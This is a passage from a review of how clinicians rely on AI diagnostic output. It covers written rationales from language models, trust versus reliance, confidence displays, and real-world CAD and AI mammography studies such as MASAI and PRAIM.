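The share of deferential participants was higher when the output came first. Among lay people it rose by 8.4 points on average, which could be due to chance. Among physicians it rose most, by 19 points, when the output came with written reasons. Columbia DBMI describes particularly strong deference under the same conditions in the published study. But each combination of order and explanation had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points is about four people. The measure also has the weakness described above.

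Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. Their evidence is suggestive, but it concerns how many people never overcame the model's errors and does not show an overall gain in accuracy.

### Persuasive reasons for wrong diagnoses

A study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, examined whether better-written reasons lead to better decisions. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases, first unaided and then with suggestions and rationales from a language model. According to RT Medical, which sells imaging software, the cases came from a Korean teaching collection and the readers chose from a list of diagnoses.

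In the study, GPT-5 received the patient's details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right 76% of the time. The older GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* credits the written descriptions for the higher accuracy, but the models also differed, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

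When the model's rationale was better, readers were less likely to reject its correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but also more likely to accept its wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour in her chest wall. The model wrongly suggested a synovial sarcoma, with a rationale that described the lump's position and appearance and scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, three of five readers had missed a fungal lung infection, and all five diagnosed it correctly after reading a rationale that scored 5.

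To illustrate the odds, suppose readers given weak rationales reject 20% of right suggestions and accept 40% of wrong ones. With better rationales, they would reject about 16.5% of right suggestions and accept about 53% of wrong ones. If everyone who rejects a wrong suggestion gets the diagnosis right, better rationales raise overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 79% of the time. A model like the stronger one in Seoul would fall slightly below that threshold. The threshold depends on the invented starting rates. It would also be lower if the example accounted for readers who reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong diagnosis, which often happens.

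The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random. A model can write a better case for a wrong diagnosis when that diagnosis is nearly right or shares most features with the correct one. Readers might have accepted such a diagnosis without any rationale. The figure of 1.71 therefore probably includes some of the effect of the diagnosis itself.

More expert readers had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), and readers who were more confident in their own answer also accepted fewer wrong suggestions. But there were only ten readers, so the difference between experts and others depends on a few people.

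*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared types of explanation in an experiment where 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with help from a model that gave written reasons, a heat map or both. Written reasons caused significant over-reliance, and adding heat maps reduced it. The maps may have helped by giving readers something to compare with the text. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung and the map highlights the right lung, a reader has reason to doubt the model's output even without knowing which is wrong.

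Explanations in that experiment were also more useful when their factual accuracy matched the accuracy of the advice, because mistakes in an explanation could then warn readers of a wrong diagnosis. Xu's method made such a warning less likely because GPT-4V was instructed to cite only signs it was certain of and to support the label it was given.

Citations could help readers check a rationale, but they may instead just make it more convincing, as fluent prose can. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested dermatology advice that came with sources. Physicians became more accurate, but the study did not test the advice without citations, so it cannot show that the sources helped. Its evidence on whether physicians resist wrong advice comes from 48 decisions, 23 of which involved recommendations that a citation appeared to support. That is too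 few for a reliable estimate, but the concern is reasonable because a physician may be reassured by a citation without opening the source, which may not support the claim.

### What stronger models might change

Spitzer and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, and GPT-4V dates from about the same time. Even GPT-5, the strongest model in the Seoul study, is weaker than the best models available at the end of 2026. The percentages in these experiments may therefore not apply to software a hospital would buy now.

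Written reasons help more, on average, when the model is more accurate. If a model were right 95% of the time and lay people reacted as they did in Xu's experiment, then in every 1,000 answers, written reasons would add about 46 correct ones where the model was right and lose about 3 where it was wrong. Radiologists would gain less, because those in Spitzer's experiment already followed correct advice about nine times in ten. Spitzer and colleagues think even the ranked list might be suitable for a sufficiently accurate model.

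As a model improves, its remaining errors could become harder to catch. They are more likely to occur in difficult cases, where readers also struggle, and the model can give more convincing reasons for them. In the Seoul study, that combination made readers more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. A hospital's overall results could therefore improve even as its radiologists corrected a smaller share of the model's errors.

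Catching errors may also stop being the main way to improve accuracy. In Spitzer's experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, and those given step-by-step reasons would have reached 80% by copying its answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes similar results from other trials. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, physicians improved with AI help but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. If a model is much better than its readers, reasons help mainly by persuading them to accept its advice, whether or not the reasons are good.

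Better image reading would make a larger difference to what the reasons can contain. A model that works from a radiologist's description cannot mention an abnormality that the radiologist overlooked. In an experiment reported by AuntMinnie, 12 readers wrote descriptions of 40 brain MRI scans, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from them. The model's accuracy closely followed the quality of the descriptions. A model that reliably found abnormalities itself could give a reader new information, as boxes on an image do when they mark a fracture the reader missed.

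Newer models also write long working notes before they answer, and some people have proposed showing these to clinicians. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a clinic that did not show its physicians these notes, largely because the notes were too long to read before each visit. The researchers later found that the confidence expressed in the notes was unrelated to whether the model's diagnosis was right, and concluded that showing the notes would probably not improve physicians' diagnoses. They did not test this on physicians, who might have used the notes in other ways, such as checking whether the model had overlooked a symptom.

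## Whether clinicians' trust can be matched to the model's reliability

Trust here means what clinicians report in a questionnaire. Only their reliance on the model, as shown by their decisions, affects the patient. Clinicians can say they trust a model and still overrule it, or say they distrust it and follow it anyway.

Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 patients. A trusting radiologist accepts 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, while a selective radiologist accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If rejecting a right answer always causes an error and rejecting a wrong one always prevents it, the trusting radiologist misdiagnoses 13.5 patients and the selective one 12. Yet the trusting radiologist would presumably rate the model higher in a questionnaire. Safety depends on the gap between how often a clinician follows right advice and how often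 they follow wrong advice, which is 5 percentage points for the trusting radiologist and 60 for the selective one.

Few studies compare clinicians' trust with the model's reliability. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), and 57 of them measured trust. Among these, 41 asked people about their trust, 17 observed their behaviour, and only 6 compared trust with whether the model was right. About half of the 57 reported that trust or willingness to use the software rose, and most of the trust results in the review by Ud Din and colleagues were also positive. Strong and colleagues warn against taking such increases as evidence that people rely on a model appropriately. At Johns Hopkins, for instance, physicians who saw boxes accepted advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, but didn't rate it as more useful.

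### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested explanations that use dermatologists' own vocabulary. Their model searches a magnified photograph of a mole for features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, then names the features and outlines them on the photograph. It is a concept bottleneck model, which means it bases its diagnosis only on the listed features.

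In the study, 116 clinicians worked through three rounds in the same order. The table gives their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | No help | Model's diagnosis | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Trust in the model's diagnosis (1 to 10) | | 6.7 | 7.0 |

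Accuracy was 0.9 points higher with the explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust and confidence rose significantly, by a reported 17.5% and 12.3%. These figures appear to be averages of the percentage change on each image. That method exaggerates increases, because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100% and a fall from 4 to 2 as 50%. The average scores rose by about 3.5%.

Clinicians agreed with the model more often when they saw explanations, including when it was wrong. If the model was right on 81% of these images, as it was in its own test, agreement with its correct diagnoses rose only from about 80% to 82%, and the gap between agreement with correct and incorrect diagnoses narrowed from about 17 points to 14. The increase for incorrect diagnoses was not statistically significant, so the gap may not have changed, but there is no sign that the explanations widened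 it.

Clinicians' trust in the model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its diagnosis, averaging 7.6 when they did and 4.8 when they did not. When both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians also trusted the model slightly more if it cited the features they had chosen. Shared reasons are some evidence that a diagnosis is right, but a model that makes the same mistake as the clinician may also cite the same features.

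The same group later tracked dermatologists' eye movements in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). The 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images, first with a model's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. The researchers had improved the model, and it now displayed only its most confident explanation. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain. On 16 images, however, 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist, and some of the gain may have come from seeing the same images twice.

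When the model gave only a diagnosis, dermatologists' eyes rested on an average of 14.2 spots if they agreed with it and 19.6 if they disagreed. When it also gave explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the model, whether or not it gave reasons, perhaps partly because people disagree more about difficult moles. The errors most likely to slip through are those the dermatologist and the model both make, and in those cases no disagreement prompts a closer look. The study did not measure trust, so it cannot show whether the dermatologists who looked more closely also trusted the model more selectively.

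### Falling trust, continued reliance

Trust and reliance diverged in an experiment with radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers. Each read three X-ray examinations of the hand or arm, first giving an opinion, then seeing a heat map, and finally seeing the model's diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The researchers deliberately used a model that did poorly on these images, getting only 12 of the study's 21 examinations right.

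| Participants' accuracy | Before any output | After the heat map | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Average trust fell by 0.7 on a five-point scale among both students and radiographers, so they seem to have noticed that the model was unreliable. Even so, they moved towards its diagnosis whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3. Students changed their minds in 32.7% of cases after seeing the model's diagnosis, and radiographers in 19.3%.

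The heat maps did not help people tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. On X-rays that showed an injury, their accuracy fell significantly after they saw the heat map and recovered only once they also saw the diagnosis. Rainey and colleagues suggest that the maps were too coarse and confused people.

The experiment has weaknesses. Forty of the 94 participants used a phone, and some left before the final trust question. Participants had also seen every image in the examination by the time they saw the diagnosis, and the extra images alone could have raised their accuracy. But the images would have helped whether or not the model was right, so they do not explain why accuracy fell where the model was wrong.

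### Wanting explanations and accepting errors

Clinicians want explanations, but we can infer little from this about how they will use them. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students, 15% of whom were students. Of those surveyed, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The participants then saw one correct and one incorrect diagnosis of a chest X-ray with each of eight kinds of explanation, and with no explanation. Across all the displays, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses.

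They rated a box on the image combined with a written report highest for clarity, completeness, speed and usefulness in practice. With that display, 32% of their own diagnoses were still wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. One published example suggests that some of them may have checked very little. The screen gives the diagnosis as atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, while the report beside it describes a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs.

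Only about four of the participants worked in radiology, and nobody read cases without help, so participants may have made some of the same errors unaided. Each display was used for two cases, so differences between displays could also reflect how hard the cases were. The survey does show that people can prefer an explanation and still make many errors with it.

### Radiologists who saw only probabilities

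Some researchers try to match clinicians' trust to a model's reliability without giving the model's reasons. They propose showing how confident the model is, withholding its doubtful outputs, having clinicians record their own opinion before seeing the model's, or dividing cases between model and clinician. The strongest case for using methods other than giving reasons is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper first released in 2023. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a model's probabilities of disease, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

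The radiologists had good general information about the model but saw no reasons for its individual predictions. The researchers explained how its developers had built it, how it had performed against other radiologists, and that it used only the X-ray. They also showed the radiologists 50 example outputs and made them pass a comprehension test.

The model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the model's but did not improve their average performance. The clinical history, which the model did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. An ideal combination of a radiologist's estimate and the model's would have had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the model alone, but the radiologists did not achieve this gain.

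The average effect was close to zero because the model's output helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists were more accurate with it when the model gave a disease a very low probability, and when they had been unsure on their own. They were less accurate with it when the model's probability was in the middle of the range, and when they had been confident on their own that the disease was absent. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these findings have no definitive test. The researchers got similar results when they defined the correct answer in several other ways.

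### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a hypothetical person who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. This person would multiply the odds of disease by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is how many times more common that evidence is in patients with the disease than in those without it.

Suppose 1 in 10 patients has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a cloudy patch that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The model also gives 40% from the same X-ray. If it is well calibrated, its output alone also has a likelihood ratio of six.

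A radiologist who treats the output as separate evidence multiplies the odds by six again to get 36 to 9, or 80%. But the model probably responded to the same patch. Among patients who have such a patch, an output of 40% might be only 1.5 times as common in those with pneumonia as in those without it. The correct odds would then be 9 to 9, or 50%.

This is one of two mistakes that best explained the radiologists' answers. The other was that they gave the model's output too little weight. In simplified form, the researchers' formula is

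log(final odds) = log(radiologist's own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the output),

where b is the weight on the model. An ideal reader has b = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for the overlap. The radiologists behaved as if b were below 1 and the overlap did not exist.

| How the radiologist combines the evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 6 to 9 | 40% |
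| Allows for the overlap | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Ignores the overlap, full weight (b = 1) | 36 to 9 | 80% |
| Ignores the overlap, half weight (b = 0.5) | 14.7 to 9 | 62% |

If doctors treat above 70%, only the radiologist who ignores the overlap and gives the output full weight makes the wrong decision. Giving the model too little weight partly offsets counting the patch twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. When a weak model largely repeats what people already know, those who double-count that information do better if they trust the model less than its accuracy warrants. The analysis involved no actual readers, but it identifies a risk that explanations could raise clinicians' trust without helping them notice the overlap.

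An explanation that named the patch might correct the mistake, as in DeGrave's example of counting old age twice, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test this. Their radiologists knew that the model used only the X-ray and still treated its output as independent, so a general description of its inputs was evidently not enough. Explaining each output might work better, but the explanation would have to be faithful, and the radiologist would have to adjust the estimate by roughly the right amount.

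Developers could instead reduce the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), another mathematical analysis, finds that double-counting causes no loss when the model's evidence is independent of the person's. A model that contributed something the radiologist had not seen, such as a comparison with thousands of earlier scans, would be safer to combine with the radiologist's judgment by multiplication than one that read the same patch again.

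### Knowing one's own accuracy

To decide when to defer to a model, clinicians also need some idea of how often they are right themselves. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined this in data from the same 227 radiologists and called a radiologist well calibrated if their average confidence was close to the share of findings they got right without the model.

Across 15 findings, the radiologists were right 90.1% of the time alone and 90.6% with the model. Those who were less accurate alone gained more from the model. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 percentage points, or about one more correct finding in 200. This difference was about as large as the average gain of 0.52 points.

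The result depends on how one measures calibration. When Martin used two other measures, the association was no longer statistically significant. An association also does not show that teaching radiologists their own error rates would help them use a model. A hospital that records radiologists' opinions before and after they see the model's output could test this with little extra work, since it already has most of the data.

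### Confidence figures and withheld outputs

Showing a model's confidence could help clinicians judge when to be careful, but the evidence that they respond to it is weak. In the 2024 melanoma study, the researchers had adjusted the displayed confidence to match the model's accuracy, yet clinicians' average trust was 6.95 for confident diagnoses and 6.96 for uncertain ones. The displayed confidence can also be misleading, as in the radiography experiment, where the model missed one injury with a stated confidence of 99.3%.

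A display might work better if it includes advice on how to act on the uncertainty. The mammography tool presented at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in late 2026 sorts the model's predictions into three zones. In one the positive result is reliable, in another the negative result is reliable, and in the third the tool suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

| | Unaided reading | Standard AI | AI with zones |
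|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The article's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between the AI conditions and unaided reading. The comparison with unaided reading implies that radiologists took part, but the article does not give their number. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies. A gain of more than 20 points over standard AI would be remarkable if it were repeated in ordinary screening.

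Software can also withhold its doubtful outputs, as the program in the German PRAIM study did. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 exams. It assigns high confidence to 80 of the 100 and is right on 98% of those, but on only 58% of the other 20. If the software withholds its outputs for those 20, clinicians see about 2 wrong outputs instead of 10 but lose about 12 right ones. That is worthwhile if they diagnose those 20 exams better without the outputs. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment apparently did better alone on doubtful cases, because the outputs that made their performance worse were those in the middle of the range.

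### Thinking before seeing the answer

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested whether people rely less on wrong advice if the software makes them think first. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation or a warning of uncertainty. Others had to answer before they saw the suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to see it.

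The designs that made people stop and think reduced over-reliance more than the simple explanations did, especially among people who enjoy demanding mental work. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The participants were not clinicians and no patient was at stake, so the experiment is better evidence about over-reliance in general than about radiology. It does suggest that a hospital that chose software based on staff preferences could end up with a less safe design.

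Results from clinicians are less encouraging. Recording a first opinion did not significantly change accuracy in Xu's dermatology experiments and made little difference in Milan. The participants in the radiography study all gave an opinion first, and wrong diagnoses from the model still lowered their accuracy. One group of Agarwal's radiologists read every X-ray without the model and then again with it, and the researchers found no sign that this order affected diagnostic quality.

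Recording each clinician's first opinion also lets a hospital measure reliance directly, instead of asking about trust, by counting how often the clinician switches to the model's answer when that answer is right and when it is wrong. In screening, the hospital would need months or years of follow-up to know which answers were right.

### Dividing the cases

If clinicians are bad at combining their own judgment with a model's output, a hospital could assign each case to one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given the model's probability: the model alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the model's output. They weighed the harm of wrong decisions against the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, either the model alone or the radiologist alone was best. Extra information would never make a radiologist who combined the evidence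 correctly do worse, so this result comes entirely from mistakes in combining it. Without those mistakes, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist who could see the output.

A Dutch group has tested a similar rule on mammograms. The model decides whether to recall the woman when it is confident, and two radiologists read the exam when it is not (HealthDay, 2025). RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* reports that the rule cut radiologists' workload by 38% on more than 40,000 exams without changing the recall or cancer detection rates. But the researchers applied the rule to past exams, so they did not measure how radiologists would behave under it. Radiologists who received only the exams on which the model was not confident would see few easy cases and might read the exams differently.

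Agarwal's model is also old, and was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays without any clinical history. A newer model that included the history would have some of the information that made the radiologists worth consulting. That might strengthen the case for automation, or it might increase the overlap between the model's information and the radiologists' and make double-counting worse.

If the model handles the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest, clinicians no longer have to decide whether to trust the model on each confident case, but someone still has to decide whether it is reliable enough to handle those cases alone. That decision rests on average results for a whole group of patients. If the model is confidently wrong about patients with a particular implant, no radiologist will see their images unless the hospital sends radiologists a random sample of the confident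 cases.

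## What happened when clinics used CAD

Clinics have acted on CAD marks for more than 25 years, and the marks have seldom come with a reason. Clinic records cover far more patients than any experiment and show how well clinicians did with unexplained output, but none of the large studies compared this with how well they did with explained output.

### Mammography CAD in the United States

The FDA approved the first CAD software for mammography in 1998. Uptake was below 5% at first, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, and rose sharply after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for mammograms read with CAD. California Healthline put the extra payment at about $20 in 2007. This meant a clinic could earn money from the software even if it did not help find cancer. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of US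 mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

The R2 ImageChecker marked suspected calcium specks with a triangle and suspected masses with an asterisk. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram first, then display the marks and look again at each marked spot. They were not supposed to drop a suspicious finding of their own because the software hadn't marked it.

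Small tests suggested that the marks helped radiologists find cancer but also led them to recall more healthy women. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a 2003 test in which 19 radiologists read 120 exams. Of these, 31 were earlier exams of women whose cancer appeared after a negative screening result. With the marks, radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings, up from 32%, but they also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings, up from 17%.

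### The 2007 and 2015 studies

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice. They examined 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 from 222,135 women at 43 centres in three states. Seven of the centres began using the ImageChecker during that time.

| Seven centres that adopted CAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
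| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recalls per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity was clear, but the rise in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance, because only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. That cancer might well be ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Ferris Hall called the results "a substantial hit to this technology" in an editorial quoted in MDedge's *Computer aided detection cut mammogram accuracy*.

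Seven centres is a small sample, and because they chose to adopt the software, something else about them may have changed at the same time. The results were similar when the researchers left out each centre's first three months with CAD, so radiologists' unfamiliarity with the marks probably does not explain the results. A follow-up study covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres up to 2006. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% at centres that adopted CAD, and sensitivity did not change.

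*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. The study covered 271 radiologists at 66 centres from 2003 to 2009, by which time many clinics had replaced film with digital images. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Neither difference was significant. The ASCO Post reports that radiologists found more DCIS with CAD than without it, but no more invasive cancer.

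Some of the radiologists had read mammograms both with and without CAD, and they were less sensitive with it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers without CAD would find about 78% with it. The interval includes anything from almost no loss to a loss of 20 percentage points. Fenton argued in a commentary that Medicare should stop paying for CAD (The Hospitalist, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*).

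### Why the early software disappointed

The software was weakest on the cancers that readers found hardest. In the 2003 test, it marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers thought the original readers should have caught, but only 5 of the 20 that had shown minimal signs. This weakness helps explain why clinics found hardly any more cancers with the software. It does not explain why specificity fell, because radiologists who ignored useless marks would have done as well as before.

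False marks explain that better. At two marks per exam, the ImageChecker placed about 2,000 marks on every 1,000 exams, only a handful of which showed cancer. Even if radiologists had dismissed 98.5% of the marks, the other 1.5% would have caused up to 30 extra recalls per 1,000 exams, roughly the increase Fenton's team found. A reason beside each mark, such as "calcium in an artery wall", might have helped radiologists dismiss more of the false ones. But they would have had to read about 2,000 reasons to find a few cancers, and software with fewer false marks would help them more.

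False marks cannot explain the results of Lehman and colleagues, because specificity was no lower with CAD. Perhaps radiologists had learned to ignore most of the marks, which would have removed both the harm and the benefit. Radiologists who read both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity with it, which fits the laboratory finding that readers relax when software leaves a cancer unmarked. Reasons attached to marks cannot prevent that error. But the clinical evidence for this account is weak, because the same radiologist may have read images from different kinds of patients with and without CAD.

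### The Swedish MASAI trial

Newer software has done much better. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results of the MASAI trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam without software.

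According to the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), one radiologist read the AI group's exams that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and marks on suspicious calcifications and masses. By default, they were to recall women whose exams were in the 1% with the highest risk, except for obvious false alarms. They therefore needed a reason to overrule the software on these exams, but not to follow it.

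If 90% of exams have one reader and 10% have two, 1,000 exams require 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports an actual reduction of 44% and the detection rates below.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
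| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They matter because a screening programme can raise its detection rate by finding harmless cancers, whereas fewer interval cancers would mean it had found some that were about to cause harm. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would count as no worse if the whole confidence interval was below 1.20, so the trial met its goal, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

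The gain in sensitivity needs cautious interpretation for the same reason. Sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found. In the AI group, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 were interval cancers, so sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2. Because women were randomly assigned to the groups, roughly 1.2 of those 1.4 cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed after the follow-up period or never. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. Only longer follow-up can show how many would have stayed harmless.

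MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can benefit from software that gives no reasons. It can't show whether reasons would have made the results better or worse, because no group received them. An average improvement may also hide new errors, and the published results don't show how often radiologists accepted a false mark or read less carefully after a low score. The radiologists knew which exams were in the AI group.

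The radiologists could also look at each marked spot and judge the tissue for themselves, so MASAI provides no evidence for acting on a score that nobody can check against the image. It also provides little evidence about countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, because it did not compare single radiologists working with and without the software.

### The German PRAIM study

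PRAIM used different software, made by the German company Vara. The software tagged some exams "normal" in the worklist before the radiologist opened them. For the most suspicious exams, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist called one of these exams normal, the software displayed an alert with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports an adjusted detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the software and 5.7 when neither did. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. Much of the gain in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to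 chance.

The study recorded what followed from the alerts among the 260,739 women in the AI group.

| Step | Exams |
|---|---|
| Software classed the exam as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, so they did not follow them automatically. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 15% of all women recalled in the study. The researchers write that the 204 cancers found this way would otherwise have been missed, although a second radiologist, reading independently, might have caught some of them.

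Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. If 2% of those women had cancer, radiologists dismissed about 23 correct alerts. An explanation might have persuaded them to accept some of these, but it might also have led them to recall more healthy women. The researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years, which should show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

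The "normal" tags raise the opposite concern, that they could make radiologists less careful. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams with this tag, or about 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where radiologists did not see the tags, they found 25 among 107,164 such exams, or about 23 per 100,000. The lower rate in the AI group is consistent with less careful reading, but the numbers of cancers are small, and the two groups sent about the same share of these exams to a consensus conference (5.2% and 5.1%). The exams may also have differed between the groups, because radiologists chose when to use the software.

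That choice is the study's main weakness. Some radiologists read the exams tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers changed their planned analysis to correct for this. Their result held up under several other methods, but it is less reliable than one from a randomised trial. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara.

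PRAIM suggests that showing alerts rarely and at the right time can provide some of the benefits people expect from explanations. The alert appeared on fewer than 1% of exams, whereas the software in the 2003 test marked 82% of cancer-free exams. Radiologists have time to examine an alert when alerts are rare, and they spent a median of 99 seconds on the highly suspicious exams, compared with 30 seconds on exams the software left unclassified. But PRAIM did not vary the timing or number of alerts, so it cannot show how much either mattered.

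Software can contribute even when the first readers don't see its output. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that Lehnen and colleagues describe, AI read exams independently and the radiologists did not know its results. As in Lehnen and colleagues' own study, a high AI score was enough to send an exam to a consensus conference. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. In this setup, the AI's reasons could be useful only at the conference, where several people look at the exam again.

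### Rejecting fewer flags for lung clots

These studies covered limited periods, and clinicians may treat software differently after years of use. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) examined 117,063 CT scans ordered to look for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. The scans were read by 389 radiologists in a large US hospital system. Eight sites introduced detection software between August 2019 and July 2022.

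The software either flagged a clot or did not. A flag moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert with a preview of the key image, overlaid with a heat map. The preview gave radiologists a limited local explanation, but they did not use it much. The typical radiologist moved the cursor over it for only about a third of the alerts.

Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans that the software flagged, and agreed with it on 97% of the others. They rejected about 30% of the flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or may have become too willing to defer to them. Fear of being blamed for a missed clot could also have made them more reluctant to reject a flag.

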